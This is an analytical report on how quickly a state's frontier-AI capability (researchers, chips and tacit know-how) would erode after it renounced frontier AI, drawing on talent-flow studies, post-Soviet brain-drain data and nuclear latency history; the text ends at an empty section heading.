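# How fast a state's AI talent, compute, data and know-how erode after it renounces frontier AI

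## What a state still holds after renouncing frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given date. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. A state renounces frontier AI when it commits not to develop such models, whether alone or under an agreement with other states. When it stops, it still has the researchers, chips, data and experience behind its earlier work. This gives it a latent capability, meaning that it could use what it still holds to build frontier AI later.

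How long this capability lasts matters to rivals, who want to know how quickly the state could go back on its word. It matters just as much to the state's own government, because a commitment that becomes practically irreversible after two years is much more serious than one it could still undo after ten. The capability probably has no single lifespan, because researchers, chips and know-how disappear for different reasons and at different speeds.

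### What training takes, and what renunciation stops

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers run the model on an enormous amount of text, code and other material, and after each batch they adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the material slightly better. In later stages, they have the model attempt tasks and reinforce whatever led to good answers.

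Training a frontier model takes a very large number of simple calculations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model then near the frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. One chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need more than three centuries to do this. Developers therefore link thousands of specialised chips through fast networks, in buildings with their own large power supply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI pauses, groups chips, data centres and electricity as compute. Compute takes time to assemble even for those with money. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about 4 months, and that the fastest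 planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months.

The other inputs are harder to count. Researchers and engineers design the model, prepare the data, keep the cluster running and decide what to do when a training run goes wrong. They need data and methods, and some of the methods are secret while others are public. They also draw on experience, part of which is tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes tacit knowledge as knowledge that no one has put into words and perhaps no one can.

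What renunciation would stop depends on its terms. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that favours a global halt, drafted a full treaty text. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips that cost roughly $30,000 each in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training algorithms, but people could keep using existing AI systems.

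Finke assumes a narrower restriction, a cap on training compute alone, and points out that it would not halt progress because data and algorithms would keep improving. Under such a cap, researchers could keep working on methods and stay in practice. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, many of them would have to stop working on their subject on the first day, although the chips would still be running.

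### The nuclear origin of the idea

Latent capability is an old concern in nuclear policy. The political scientist Scott Sagan asked in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* how quickly governments with different levels of expertise and technology could develop a nuclear weapon if they chose to. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) distinguish several conditions that writers often conflate. A state with nuclear latency has accumulated relevant technology as a by-product of peaceful or other military programmes, has no plan for a weapon, and would need more than about two years to make one. A hedging state builds up the option on purpose. A threshold state could have a first explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. In the AI case, latent capability includes both what a state retains by accident and what it keeps on purpose,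 since a laid-off engineer can return to work whether or not anyone planned for it.

Japan, the standard example, has had many of the technical capabilities for nuclear weapons since the 1970s, above all the ability to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Levite and Dalton judge that it could probably build weapons within months, though they see little public evidence of an active plan to do so. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), counted 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) conservatively puts the plutonium needed for one first-generation weapon at 8 kilograms. The agency inspects the material in Japan and concluded that all of it had remained in peaceful use.

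Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, apply the idea of nuclear latency to AI and propose that Europe build "AI latency". The comparison is useful, but it fails in two ways that affect how fast a renounced option erodes. First, plutonium lasts in storage. Japan's accounts for 2025 show a loss of about 2.3 kilograms to radioactive decay, less than 0.03 percent of the domestic stock, and nothing a state needs for frontier AI is likely to last that well. Second, the amount of plutonium needed for a first nuclear weapon doesn't change. Eight kilograms is enough today and will be enough in 2040, whereas a model that counts as frontier AI this year will be ordinary in a few years if anyone keeps developing AI.

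### Why the rates need indirect evidence

As of December 2026, no state has renounced frontier AI. The closest collective step came in September, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release, common standards and perhaps a new international body. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, and the signatories did not offer to stop developing anything (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On the same day, the US president told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI (Digital Journal, 2026, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*). Legislators in the United States and Britain want to ban superintelligent AI, but *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) cites only bills.

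Because there is no case to observe, any rate of loss has to be inferred from related evidence. Records of talent flows show what share of AI researchers leave a country or an employer each year, but they come from a boom, in which most people who leave one laboratory join another. Operators of large clusters have published how often their chips fail, though under much heavier loads than an idle or half-used cluster would see. Aircraft makers, shipyards and weapons laboratories have stopped producing something and later tried to start again. Their experience gives some measure of how much know-how is lost, but mostly in technologies that change more slowly than AI. Formal models of AI pauses, such as Gan's, handle the interaction between states well, but their numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

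### Measuring the loss

The simplest assumption is that a state loses the same share of whatever remains every year. If S(0) is the stock of an input on the day of renunciation and d is the annual exit rate, the stock after t years is

S(t) = S(0)(1 − d)^t

The half-life is the time at which the stock has fallen to half. Setting (1 − d)^t equal to ½ and solving for t gives

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d)

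Suppose a state has 1,000 researchers with frontier experience and 10 percent of those still there leave each year. It loses 100 in the first year, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. About 590 are left after five years and 349 after ten. The half-life is ln 2 / −ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years.

The constant rate d is a simplification. People may well leave fastest just after the announcement, with the most employable going first, and chips may fail more often as they age. A single value of d would then understate the early loss of people and the late loss of chips.

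The formula describes absolute decay, the loss of an input measured against its own starting amount. Relative decay measures the input against what the frontier needs, or what rivals hold, at the later date. Relative decay can occur without any absolute decay. For example, a state might hold 100,000 of the world's 1 million AI chips. If none of its chips fail and the world total doubles, the state has lost nothing in absolute terms, but its share has fallen from 10 percent to 5.

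One formula combines both kinds of loss. If a state loses a fraction d of its stock each year and the world total grows by a factor g, the state's share after t years is its starting share multiplied by ((1 − d)/g)^t. With a 10 percent annual loss and a world total that doubles yearly, the share shrinks to 45 percent of its former size each year. With no loss at all, it would still shrink to 50 percent. While others keep building at that speed, their growth causes nearly all of the decline, and maintaining the old stock slows it only slightly. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which would cut an unchanged stock to a sixteenth of its former share in two years.

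### Who else stops, and what the state keeps

Relative decay depends on whether others continue developing frontier AI. If one state stops and its rivals continue, it falls behind as fast as the frontier advances. A state that stops while in the lead has a short grace period before rivals catch up, and estimates of its length differ. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. Gan assumes a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up.

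The reason for the longer figure is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader to those behind. In the simple version of Gan's model the follower advances through its own research at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap G each month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the rate a + δG. It reaches zero after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months, where G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down. Gan did not derive the twelve months, however. Both the lag and the catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan worked backwards from them to find that about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress would have to come from diffusion. If Chinese laboratories depend less than that on American work, the true figure lies closer to the six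 months of Scher and colleagues.

If all states stop together, the frontier stands still, or creeps forward if the agreement caps only compute, and most of the relative decay disappears. Latent capability can even grow. In Gan's model, companies keep installing chips during the pause, and research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, compared with 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two. Gan's equations leave out researchers leaving and teams falling out of practice, so the result shows what growing hardware would do if people and skills stayed intact. A treaty that also limited chip production would weaken the effect.

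A state may also give up frontier training but keep a civilian AI industry, whether or not other states stop. This is the closest counterpart to Japan with its power reactors and reprocessing plants. The companies still have customers, so they have reason to replace old chips and pay engineers. In Gan's calibration, a laboratory at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for research into stronger models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Renunciation would not affect the share that serves customers. A civilian industry mainly slows absolute decay. It does less to preserve experience with the largest training runs, because nobody in the country would be doing any.

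### Restart time

The most practical measure of a state's latent capability is restart time, which is how long the state would take to obtain a model with a specified capability after deciding to resume. Nuclear analysts use a close equivalent. *Nuclear Weapons Latency* defines latency as the expected time a state without nuclear weapons would take to develop a deliverable one, given its current progress and intentions.

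Levite and Dalton list five things a nuclear threshold state has to develop, from fissile material to military procedures. Assessments usually concentrate on the time needed to produce enough fissile material for one weapon, because that is the easiest part to observe and quantify. Levite and Dalton think the results could be very misleading. They add that a programme's own experts may underestimate how hard it is to fit the parts together if they have never done it. Analysts of AI will be tempted to count chips, but a restart time estimated from chips alone would have the same weakness.

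A state's restart time also depends on which model it wants to build. Suppose it stops in 2027 while others continue, and resumes in 2032. If it aims for the 2027 frontier, it may need fewer chips than it would have in 2027, because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that lower the compute needed for a given capability. If someone has released an open-weight model of that standard, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the restart time is close to zero. If the state aims for the 2032 frontier, it has to make up five years of growth in compute and unpublished methods while its rivals keep advancing, and it may never catch up. The old and current frontiers roughly coincide only if all states stopped together.

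## Researchers who emigrate or move to other work

Researchers are the only part of a state's latent capability that can choose to leave. After a renunciation, some would take jobs at foreign laboratories, others would move to different work at home, and a few would retire. New people would join, and some of those who left might come back. The number of researchers the state still has after five years depends on how many leave, join and return.

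A state's remaining AI talent can reasonably be counted as everyone who has worked on a frontier model, still lives in the country and still does work close enough to AI development to return to it. An engineer who lost her frontier job and joined a company that runs existing models for customers would still count, but one who became a fund manager would not.

### The stock equation

If S(t) is the number of such people in year t, the number a year later is

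S(t+1) = S(t)(1 − e − w − r) + N(t) + B(t)

Here e, w and r are the shares of researchers lost each year to emigration, other work and retirement, and they add up to the annual exit rate d. N(t) is the number of new entrants and B(t) the number who come back. If nobody joins or returns, an exit rate of 10 percent leaves 59 percent of the researchers after five years, and a rate of 25 percent leaves 24 percent, with a half-life of 2.4 years.

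A steady inflow changes the result a good deal. If I people join or return each year, the stock settles towards a floor of I/d:

S(t) = I/d + (S(0) − I/d)(1 − d)^t

If a state starts with 1,000 researchers and each year loses 25 percent of its researchers and gains 50 new ones, the total falls toward a floor of 200. After five years it has 390 researchers, compared with 237 if no one joins.

However, a state that has renounced frontier AI should expect N to be close to zero. Its universities can still teach machine learning, but nobody can gain experience of a frontier training run in the country, so graduates would need further training before they could replace the people who left. Anyone with recent frontier experience would have to come from abroad.

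A state loses more when a researcher leaves for a rival's laboratory than when she takes other work at home. An engineer who joins a domestic bank is still in the country, and the government could try to hire her back. One who joins a rival's laboratory also adds to the rival's talent. If two states have 1,000 researchers each and 100 move from one to the other, the first loses 10 percent of its researchers, but the ratio of its researchers to the second's falls by 18 percent.

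### What talent counts measure

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026) is the largest recent count of where AI researchers work. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and the study samples more than 10,000 of those authors. Of the sample, 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. Three years earlier, 27 percent worked in China and 46 percent in the United States.

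Ma and Yang count authors as coming from the country where they earned their first degree. A country's retention rate is the share of these authors who now work there. The rate was 89 percent for the United States, 77 percent for South Korea, 69 percent for China (up from 57 percent in 2022) and 60 percent for Europe.

The losses of 31 percent for China and 11 percent for the United States are career outcomes rather than exit rates. They compare where people took their first degree with where they work now, which may be two years later or thirty. Someone who left for a doctorate and came home counts as retained. If China's 31 percent left evenly over five years, the annual rate would be about 7 percent, and over twenty years it would be under 2 percent. In practice many leave once, for graduate school, before they have any frontier experience to take with them. The sample also omits anyone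 who has stopped publishing, so it can't measure moves to other occupations.

In the same study, the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures are close to the difference between the number of authors working in each country and the number with a first degree from it, which suggests that they count moves over whole careers rather than in a single year.

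Measuring an exit rate requires following the same people over time. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers who had taken their first degrees in China, worked or studied at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere, an exit rate of about 2.3 percent a year. With a sample of only 100, the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from 1 to 4 percent.

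The low figure is striking because these people had reasons to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays, suspicion of espionage and a Chinese industry that increasingly offered work at the frontier. But American industry offered such work too, and many of the 87 moved from universities into companies during those six years. So 2.3 percent is roughly the rate at which mobile researchers leave when they can do the best work in their field where they already are. They would lose that reason to stay if the state renounced frontier AI.

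### Movement between laboratories

Researchers move between employers much more readily than between countries. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described a series of prominent departures. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines within a year, and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Meta spent heavily on recruits, several of whom soon left.

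These individual cases don't establish a turnover rate, but they suggest why researchers move. Money matters, and some researchers expect their bargaining power to fall once AI systems automate more of their work. Top researchers also told Axios that they care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to follow their own technical approach. After a renunciation, a government could match salaries for a while but could not offer the same computing power or influence, at least for frontier models.

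Most AI researchers who change jobs go from one American company to another, which leaves the national stock of talent unchanged. Renunciation stops frontier work at all the country's laboratories at once, so a researcher who would normally have gone to a domestic competitor has to choose between a foreign laboratory and different work. Normal turnover could then turn into emigration quite quickly.

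At the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, the core of a successful team with a project to finish seems to have held together during a bidding war. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Johnston and Zegart, examined the 223 people behind DeepSeek's first five papers in 2025. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution and Stanford University covered seven papers and 356 authors. A key team of 31 people appeared on all seven papers, and the key team in the first study also had 31 members. If the rule for membership was the same, nobody dropped out, because adding papers can only shrink a group that has to appear on every one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because papers sometimes credit people who have already left, and no departures among 31 people in a year is still compatible with an exit rate of up to about 9 percent.

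The same study found that 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. China, at least, can now produce much of a frontier workforce alone, and it relies less on other countries for new researchers than it once did.

### Russian science after 1991

The largest measured collapse of a scientific workforce followed the end of the Soviet Union. Dezhina and Graham (2002), in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*, report that the state budget paid for about 97 percent of science in the late 1980s, and that total spending on civilian science then fell to about a third of its 1990 level. They also give each year's research and development workforce as a percentage of its 1990 size. The yearly changes below are calculated from those percentages.

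| Year | Staff, % of 1990 | Change on year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 86.3 | −14% |
| 1992 | 78.9 | −9% |
| 1993 | 67.7 | −14% |
| 1994 | 56.9 | −16% |
| 1995 | 54.6 | −4% |
| 1996 | 51.0 | −7% |
| 1997 | 48.1 | −6% |
| 1998 | 44.0 | −9% |
| 1999 | 44.9 | +2% |

The average loss was 13 percent a year until 1994 and 6 percent a year for the next four years, so a constant exit rate describes it poorly. People with better options elsewhere left early, and those who remained were less likely to leave.

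These are net figures, so they don't show how many people joined while others left. They also include many people who had stopped doing research, because institute directors let them stay officially employed while they earned a living elsewhere. Dezhina and Graham repeat an anecdotal estimate that only about a tenth of researchers worked in science full time. The number of active researchers therefore probably fell faster than the table suggests.

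Emigration accounted for very little of Russia's loss of researchers. The Russian science ministry counted about 2,000 permanent emigrants a year between 1991 and 1996, and Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that ten people left science for other work inside Russia for every one who went abroad. Shiltsev (2025), in *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists*, finds the same ratio over the 1990s and 2000s, when about half of Russia's researchers left the profession, some 45 percent stayed active and about 5 percent, or 15,000 to 20,000 people, emigrated for good. Estimates of emigration are uncertain, ranging from 7,000 to 40,000 for 1993 to 1996, but even the highest is far below the hundreds of thousands who changed occupation.

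Losses also varied greatly between institutions. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) cites government estimates that by 1993 the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the basic research, had lost 6.5 percent of its 1991 researchers, while industrial science had lost 31 percent and higher education 35 percent. Weapons laboratories also kept most of their staff. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996) reports that the staff of Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons centre, fell from about 25,000 in the 1980s to 20,000, by which time employment of research specialists across the former Soviet Union had dropped by 44 percent in four years.

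For a state giving up frontier AI, the Soviet record suggests an exit rate of 10 to 15 percent in the first years if funding collapses, and perhaps 3 percent in institutions that the state continues to protect. The AI rate is likely to be higher for two reasons. Soviet scientists had little experience of foreign job markets, and Western universities could absorb only so many of them, whereas AI researchers already work in an international market that competes for them. The Soviet state also let its physicists continue their research, and many did so even when it stopped paying them properly, because they loved the subject or had no alternative. A state that renounces frontier AI would tell its researchers to stop that work.

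Another difference, however, would reduce the loss of talent. Russian scientists who went into business usually left research altogether, because the country had little private demand for it. AI researchers who stop training frontier models can find paid AI work almost anywhere, including at home. Many who would have been counted as lost in Russia would therefore still be available to the state.

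### Paying scientists to stay

Western governments feared that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a sister centre in Kyiv followed. The centres paid weapons scientists directly for civilian research. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit for the US Congress, puts their pay at $20 to $22 a day, while the average wage in Russia was about $4 a day.

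By March 1996 about 12,500 people had received some salary from the Moscow centre. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) concluded that the centre had met its main aim, a modest one, of providing civilian work. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, credit it with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home, though Lehman had an interest in its success because he chaired its governing board. It is harder to tell whether the scientists would have left without the centre.

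The payments may not have been decisive. At Arzamas-16 they supported some 1,200 scientists for about half their time, or 600 full-time posts in an organisation of 20,000, so most of those who stayed did so without the centre's help. In 2000, according to GAO, American-funded projects employed about 6,500 of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, and three-quarters of them worked on the projects for four and a half months or less. The State Department knew little about what the scientists did for the rest of the year.

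Few Russian weapons scientists seem to have wanted to leave. The sociologist Valentin Tikhonov surveyed five nuclear cities for the Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001). More than 62 percent of employees earned under $50 a month and 58 percent of experts had second jobs, yet only 14 percent of the experts wanted to work outside Russia. At three missile enterprises, 25 percent would have liked to emigrate.

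Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber asked more than 600 Russian scientists whether they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The Wilson Center's summary of their results, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that 12 percent of those with Western grants said they would, compared with 25 percent of those without. The survey measured willingness to move, not actual departures. The State Department paid for it to evaluate its own programme, and the atomic energy ministry kept Ball and Gerber out of its institutes. Scientists who win grants may also have better prospects at home anyway.

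Ganguli avoided this last problem by studying a grant programme with an eligibility cutoff. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any basic scientist in the former Soviet Union who had published three papers in recognised journals since 1988. Scientists who narrowly qualified were much like those who narrowly missed, so a difference in their later careers could be attributed to the money. Among scientists near the threshold, the grant raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from a baseline of 50 percent. It had this effect outside Moscow, where other funding was scarce. In Moscow the grant did not affect who stayed in science, but it reduced emigration among those who did. Ganguli (2017), the journal version of *Saving Soviet Science*, again found that the grants kept people in science and that the effects lasted.

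A single year's pay kept some people in science for a decade because their alternatives were so poor. Frontier AI researchers have far better options, which a government would have to compete with every year.

The form of support also affected how many researchers emigrated. Dezhina's *Brain Drain and New Mechanisms of Funding in Russian Science* compares two American exchange programmes. One brought Russians over for a year of applied research, and 35 percent of them later emigrated. The other funded up to six months of basic research, and 14 percent of its participants emigrated. Grants for work in Russia tended to keep researchers there. A government that sent idle AI researchers to foreign laboratories to stay in practice would also risk losing them, and the risk would probably be larger because those laboratories would be glad to keep them.

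### Russian programmers after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the mobilisation that September, drove out many IT specialists, who are much closer to AI researchers in skills and mobility. According to Interfax's *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022* (2022), Russia's digital development minister told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, some 10 percent of the total, had left in 2022 and stayed abroad. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023) put the possible loss at one developer in four.

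*Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) helps to explain the gap between these estimates. Wachs had recorded the locations of highly active software developers in February 2021, and he looked up the Russian ones again after the invasion of Ukraine. By November 2022, 11.1 percent of them listed a new country, compared with 2.8 percent of developers in similar countries of the region. Another 13.2 percent had hidden their location. If none of those who hid it had left, emigration was about 8 percentage points above normal. If all of them had, 24 percent of the Russian developers had left in total, close to the newspaper's one in four. Most of this movement happened within nine months.

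A first-year exit rate of 8 to 24 percent through emigration alone is far above anything in the Soviet record. These people had portable skills, and fear of conscription gave them a stronger and more immediate reason to leave than a ban on large training runs would. But the minister also said that 80 percent of those who left still worked for Russian companies. A programmer can write the same code in Tbilisi as in Moscow, so Russia lost fewer workers than residents. An AI researcher who emigrates after a renunciation would have no frontier project at home to work on remotely, and would most likely work for a rival.

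If a state renounces frontier AI alone while rivals keep hiring, its losses would therefore plausibly start near the upper Russian figure and then slow as the Soviet losses did. If 25 percent of the researchers leave in the first year and 10 percent of the remainder leave in each later year, 49 percent are left after five years. If all the leading states stop together, no foreign laboratory can offer frontier work, so the losses should look more like the Soviet ones, with most leavers changing occupation in their own country. A civilian AI industry would absorb many of them, and an exit rate of 5 to 10 percent seems reasonable. These rates are judgements from imperfect parallels, and the 25 percent rate for the first year is the least certain.

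### Whether the best leave first

If the most capable researchers leave soonest, the state loses ability faster than it loses people, and a headcount understates the loss. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers are exceptional and leave at 25 percent a year, while the other 900 leave at 10 percent. After five years 555 people remain, but only 24 of them are from the exceptional group. If that group had supplied half of the workforce's ability, the state would have 55 percent of its researchers left but only 41 percent of its ability.

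Much of the evidence suggests that leading researchers are among the first to leave. Wachs found that the developers who left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine were significantly more active and better connected to other developers than those who stayed. According to Dezhina, more than half of the 100 most-cited Russian researchers lived abroad by the mid-1990s. An Austrian research institute quoted by the National Research Council also concluded that leading researchers were the first to go. Mathematics suffered particularly. The NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) reports that over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and the Harvard mathematician Arthur Jaffe told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that the mathematical culture they left behind had virtually collapsed.

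Star researchers are more likely to emigrate mostly because foreign employers can identify them from their publications and pay for the move. This selection applies mainly to emigration, not to moves into other work, and it weakened as emigration grew. About 70 percent of the researchers who left Russia in the first wave, around 1990, found scientific work abroad. In 1992 and 1993, when the outflow peaked, only 20 to 40 percent did. The later emigrants included many scientists who wanted to leave Russia for reasons unrelated to their work.

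Researchers who changed occupation at home were a different group from those who emigrated. Directors told the Council that young researchers went into business in disproportionate numbers and that this hurt their institutes more than emigration did. Dezhina and Graham's figures show the effect on age structure, with the share of Russian researchers in their thirties falling from 24 percent in 1994 to 18 percent in 1998. Young researchers left because they could still start a new career, and their scientific reputation mattered little because commercial employers in Moscow had no use for a citation record.

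Both processes would affect AI researchers, but the people who matter most for a frontier model may not be the most visible. Publications and prizes identify inventors of methods well, but they are much less useful for identifying the engineers who keep a large training run going. Rival laboratories would know many of these engineers through former colleagues and could try to recruit whole teams. By 1996 Russians were already using the term "organized emigration" for entire laboratories that were ready to leave together.

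When researchers emigrate, a rival may gain less than the state loses. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the Soviet arrivals became less productive, and that more of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing, because good positions were limited and the newcomers took some of them. The same could happen in AI if computing power limits how many researchers a frontier laboratory can use well. A hundred emigrants would then add less than a hundred researchers' work to the rival's progress.

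### Whether emigrants come back

Russia's experience in the 1990s gives little support to the idea that a good offer can bring emigrant researchers home. Dezhina and Graham report that researchers returned only in isolated cases, and that quite a few of those who did went into management or programming rather than fundamental research. According to figures Shiltsev cites, for every 1,000 published researchers in Russia in 2000, 21.4 moved abroad and 12.7 moved in. That inflow is larger than "isolated cases" suggests, but it includes foreigners and people who went back and forth between two posts.

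Russia made its first serious attempt to reverse the loss in 2010, two decades after the collapse, when oil revenue allowed it to offer large grants to leading scientists from abroad. It awarded 40 grants in the first round and 39 in the second. One recipient, the ocean scientist Koltermann, told The Moscow Times that he had spent much of his time fighting bureaucracy. With at least 15,000 emigrants to replace, the 79 grants would not have restored the old workforce even if every recipient had been a returning Russian.

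Russian and Ukrainian sources disagree about how many of the programmers who left Russia in 2022 have returned. In April 2024 the Russian ministry said that two-thirds had, according to The Moscow Times' *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says* (2024). The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia's IT Industry Loses Personnel and Control* (2025) puts returns at only about 300 a year, out of more than 20,000 departures in three years. Each side in the war has a reason to prefer its own number. A high return rate is at least plausible in this case, because most of the emigrants had kept their Russian employers and some had left only to avoid the draft.

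China has been more successful. In the updated DeepSeek study, 70 percent of the authors with international careers had ended up in China, including most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States. The study sampled only people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so it left out their compatriots who stayed in America and does not give a return rate. Sheehan and Zhuang began with a sample of people in the United States and found that only 10 percent had gone to China in six years.

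Those ten were unusually valuable, though. Two founded companies and two took leading roles at large technology firms. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned in 2023 to start Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest with open weights. A few returners of this quality can matter more to a restart than several hundred ordinary engineers. Sheehan and Zhuang attribute part of China's appeal to the chance to do frontier research there without working in a second language. A state that has renounced frontier AI can't offer such work, so returns will probably stay low until it decides to resume.

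After that day the emigrants become more attractive recruits than when they left. Colleagues who stayed at home will have gone years without practice, while those at foreign laboratories will have worked on every generation of models in between. They will also be expensive, and some will have families, citizenship and contracts that tie them to the other country. Emigrants can still keep in contact without returning. Around a quarter of the researchers in a study of Russian mathematics that RFE/RL described held both Russian and Western posts, and many Russian emigrants ran joint projects with their old institutes. Pure mathematicians can share their results freely, however, whereas a frontier laboratory would be unlikely to let an employee hold a second post with a competitor that was starting up again.

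## How organisations forget what they no longer practise

A researcher who stays in the country is less useful to a restart if she has forgotten how to do the work, or if the people she did it with have gone. How much less depends on the kind of knowledge involved. People can record explicit knowledge in words or symbols, so a stranger can use it years later. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that nobody has written down, and it mostly passes between people as they work together. For example, most adults can ride a bicycle but couldn't explain how, and they teach their children by showing them and letting them make mistakes.

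Explicit knowledge that exists in many copies is hard to lose, short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge weakens when people stop using it, and it can die out if the last practitioners retire without training anyone. Later generations may recover it, as some archaeologists believe they have done with flint toolmaking. But they have no complete instructions to follow, so recovering it is not necessarily easier than developing it the first time.

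### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie sets out an argument, first published with Graham Spinardi in 1995, that nuclear weapons could be uninvented if building them takes tacit knowledge. After a break of perhaps two generations in design and production, successors would inherit drawings, reports and old warheads that they could not simply copy. They could still build nuclear weapons, but in a sense they would have to invent them again. Nuclear strategists usually assume that the bomb cannot be uninvented, because the physics is public.

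The first part of the evidence comes from the wartime bomb project. By April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber lectured to the first recruits at Los Alamos, physicists understood the basic idea of an atomic bomb and could roughly calculate its power. An early plan for the laboratory provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the extra work came from a gap in explicit knowledge, since plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples physicists had studied before. Much of the rest was practical engineering, such as casting unfamiliar metals and making explosives more precisely than anyone had needed before.

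MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them American. By the late 1980s these laboratories simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers regarded every program as an approximation. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. Designers learned to judge when to trust a program by working beside senior colleagues for years and seeing their predictions fail in tests. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook and gave up. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

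The third part of the evidence was the record of later bomb programmes. If drawings and published physics were enough to build a bomb, countries that started later should have finished faster. The durations below come from MacKenzie's approximate dates for each programme.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
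| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed diagram and description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known help with the design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but no design |

Every nuclear weapons programme after the American one took longer, including the two that set out to copy the American bomb. When the head of the Soviet design team asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still took several years to make a central part of it work.

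This record is weaker evidence than it appears. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The later programmes' first tests also all seem to have worked, which is some evidence against the view that success depends on skills a country can only get from people who already have them.

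Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, did not have to produce its own materials because it could draw on the national stock. It opened in September 1952 with formal access to Los Alamos's documents, but relations between the two laboratories were bad and few of its staff had designed a weapon. Its first two devices failed in 1953, and it had no successful test until March 1955. Because Livermore had deliberately tried an unproven design, those two and a half years may not be a fair measure of how long it takes to learn what documents leave out.

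### Why the second attempt should be easier

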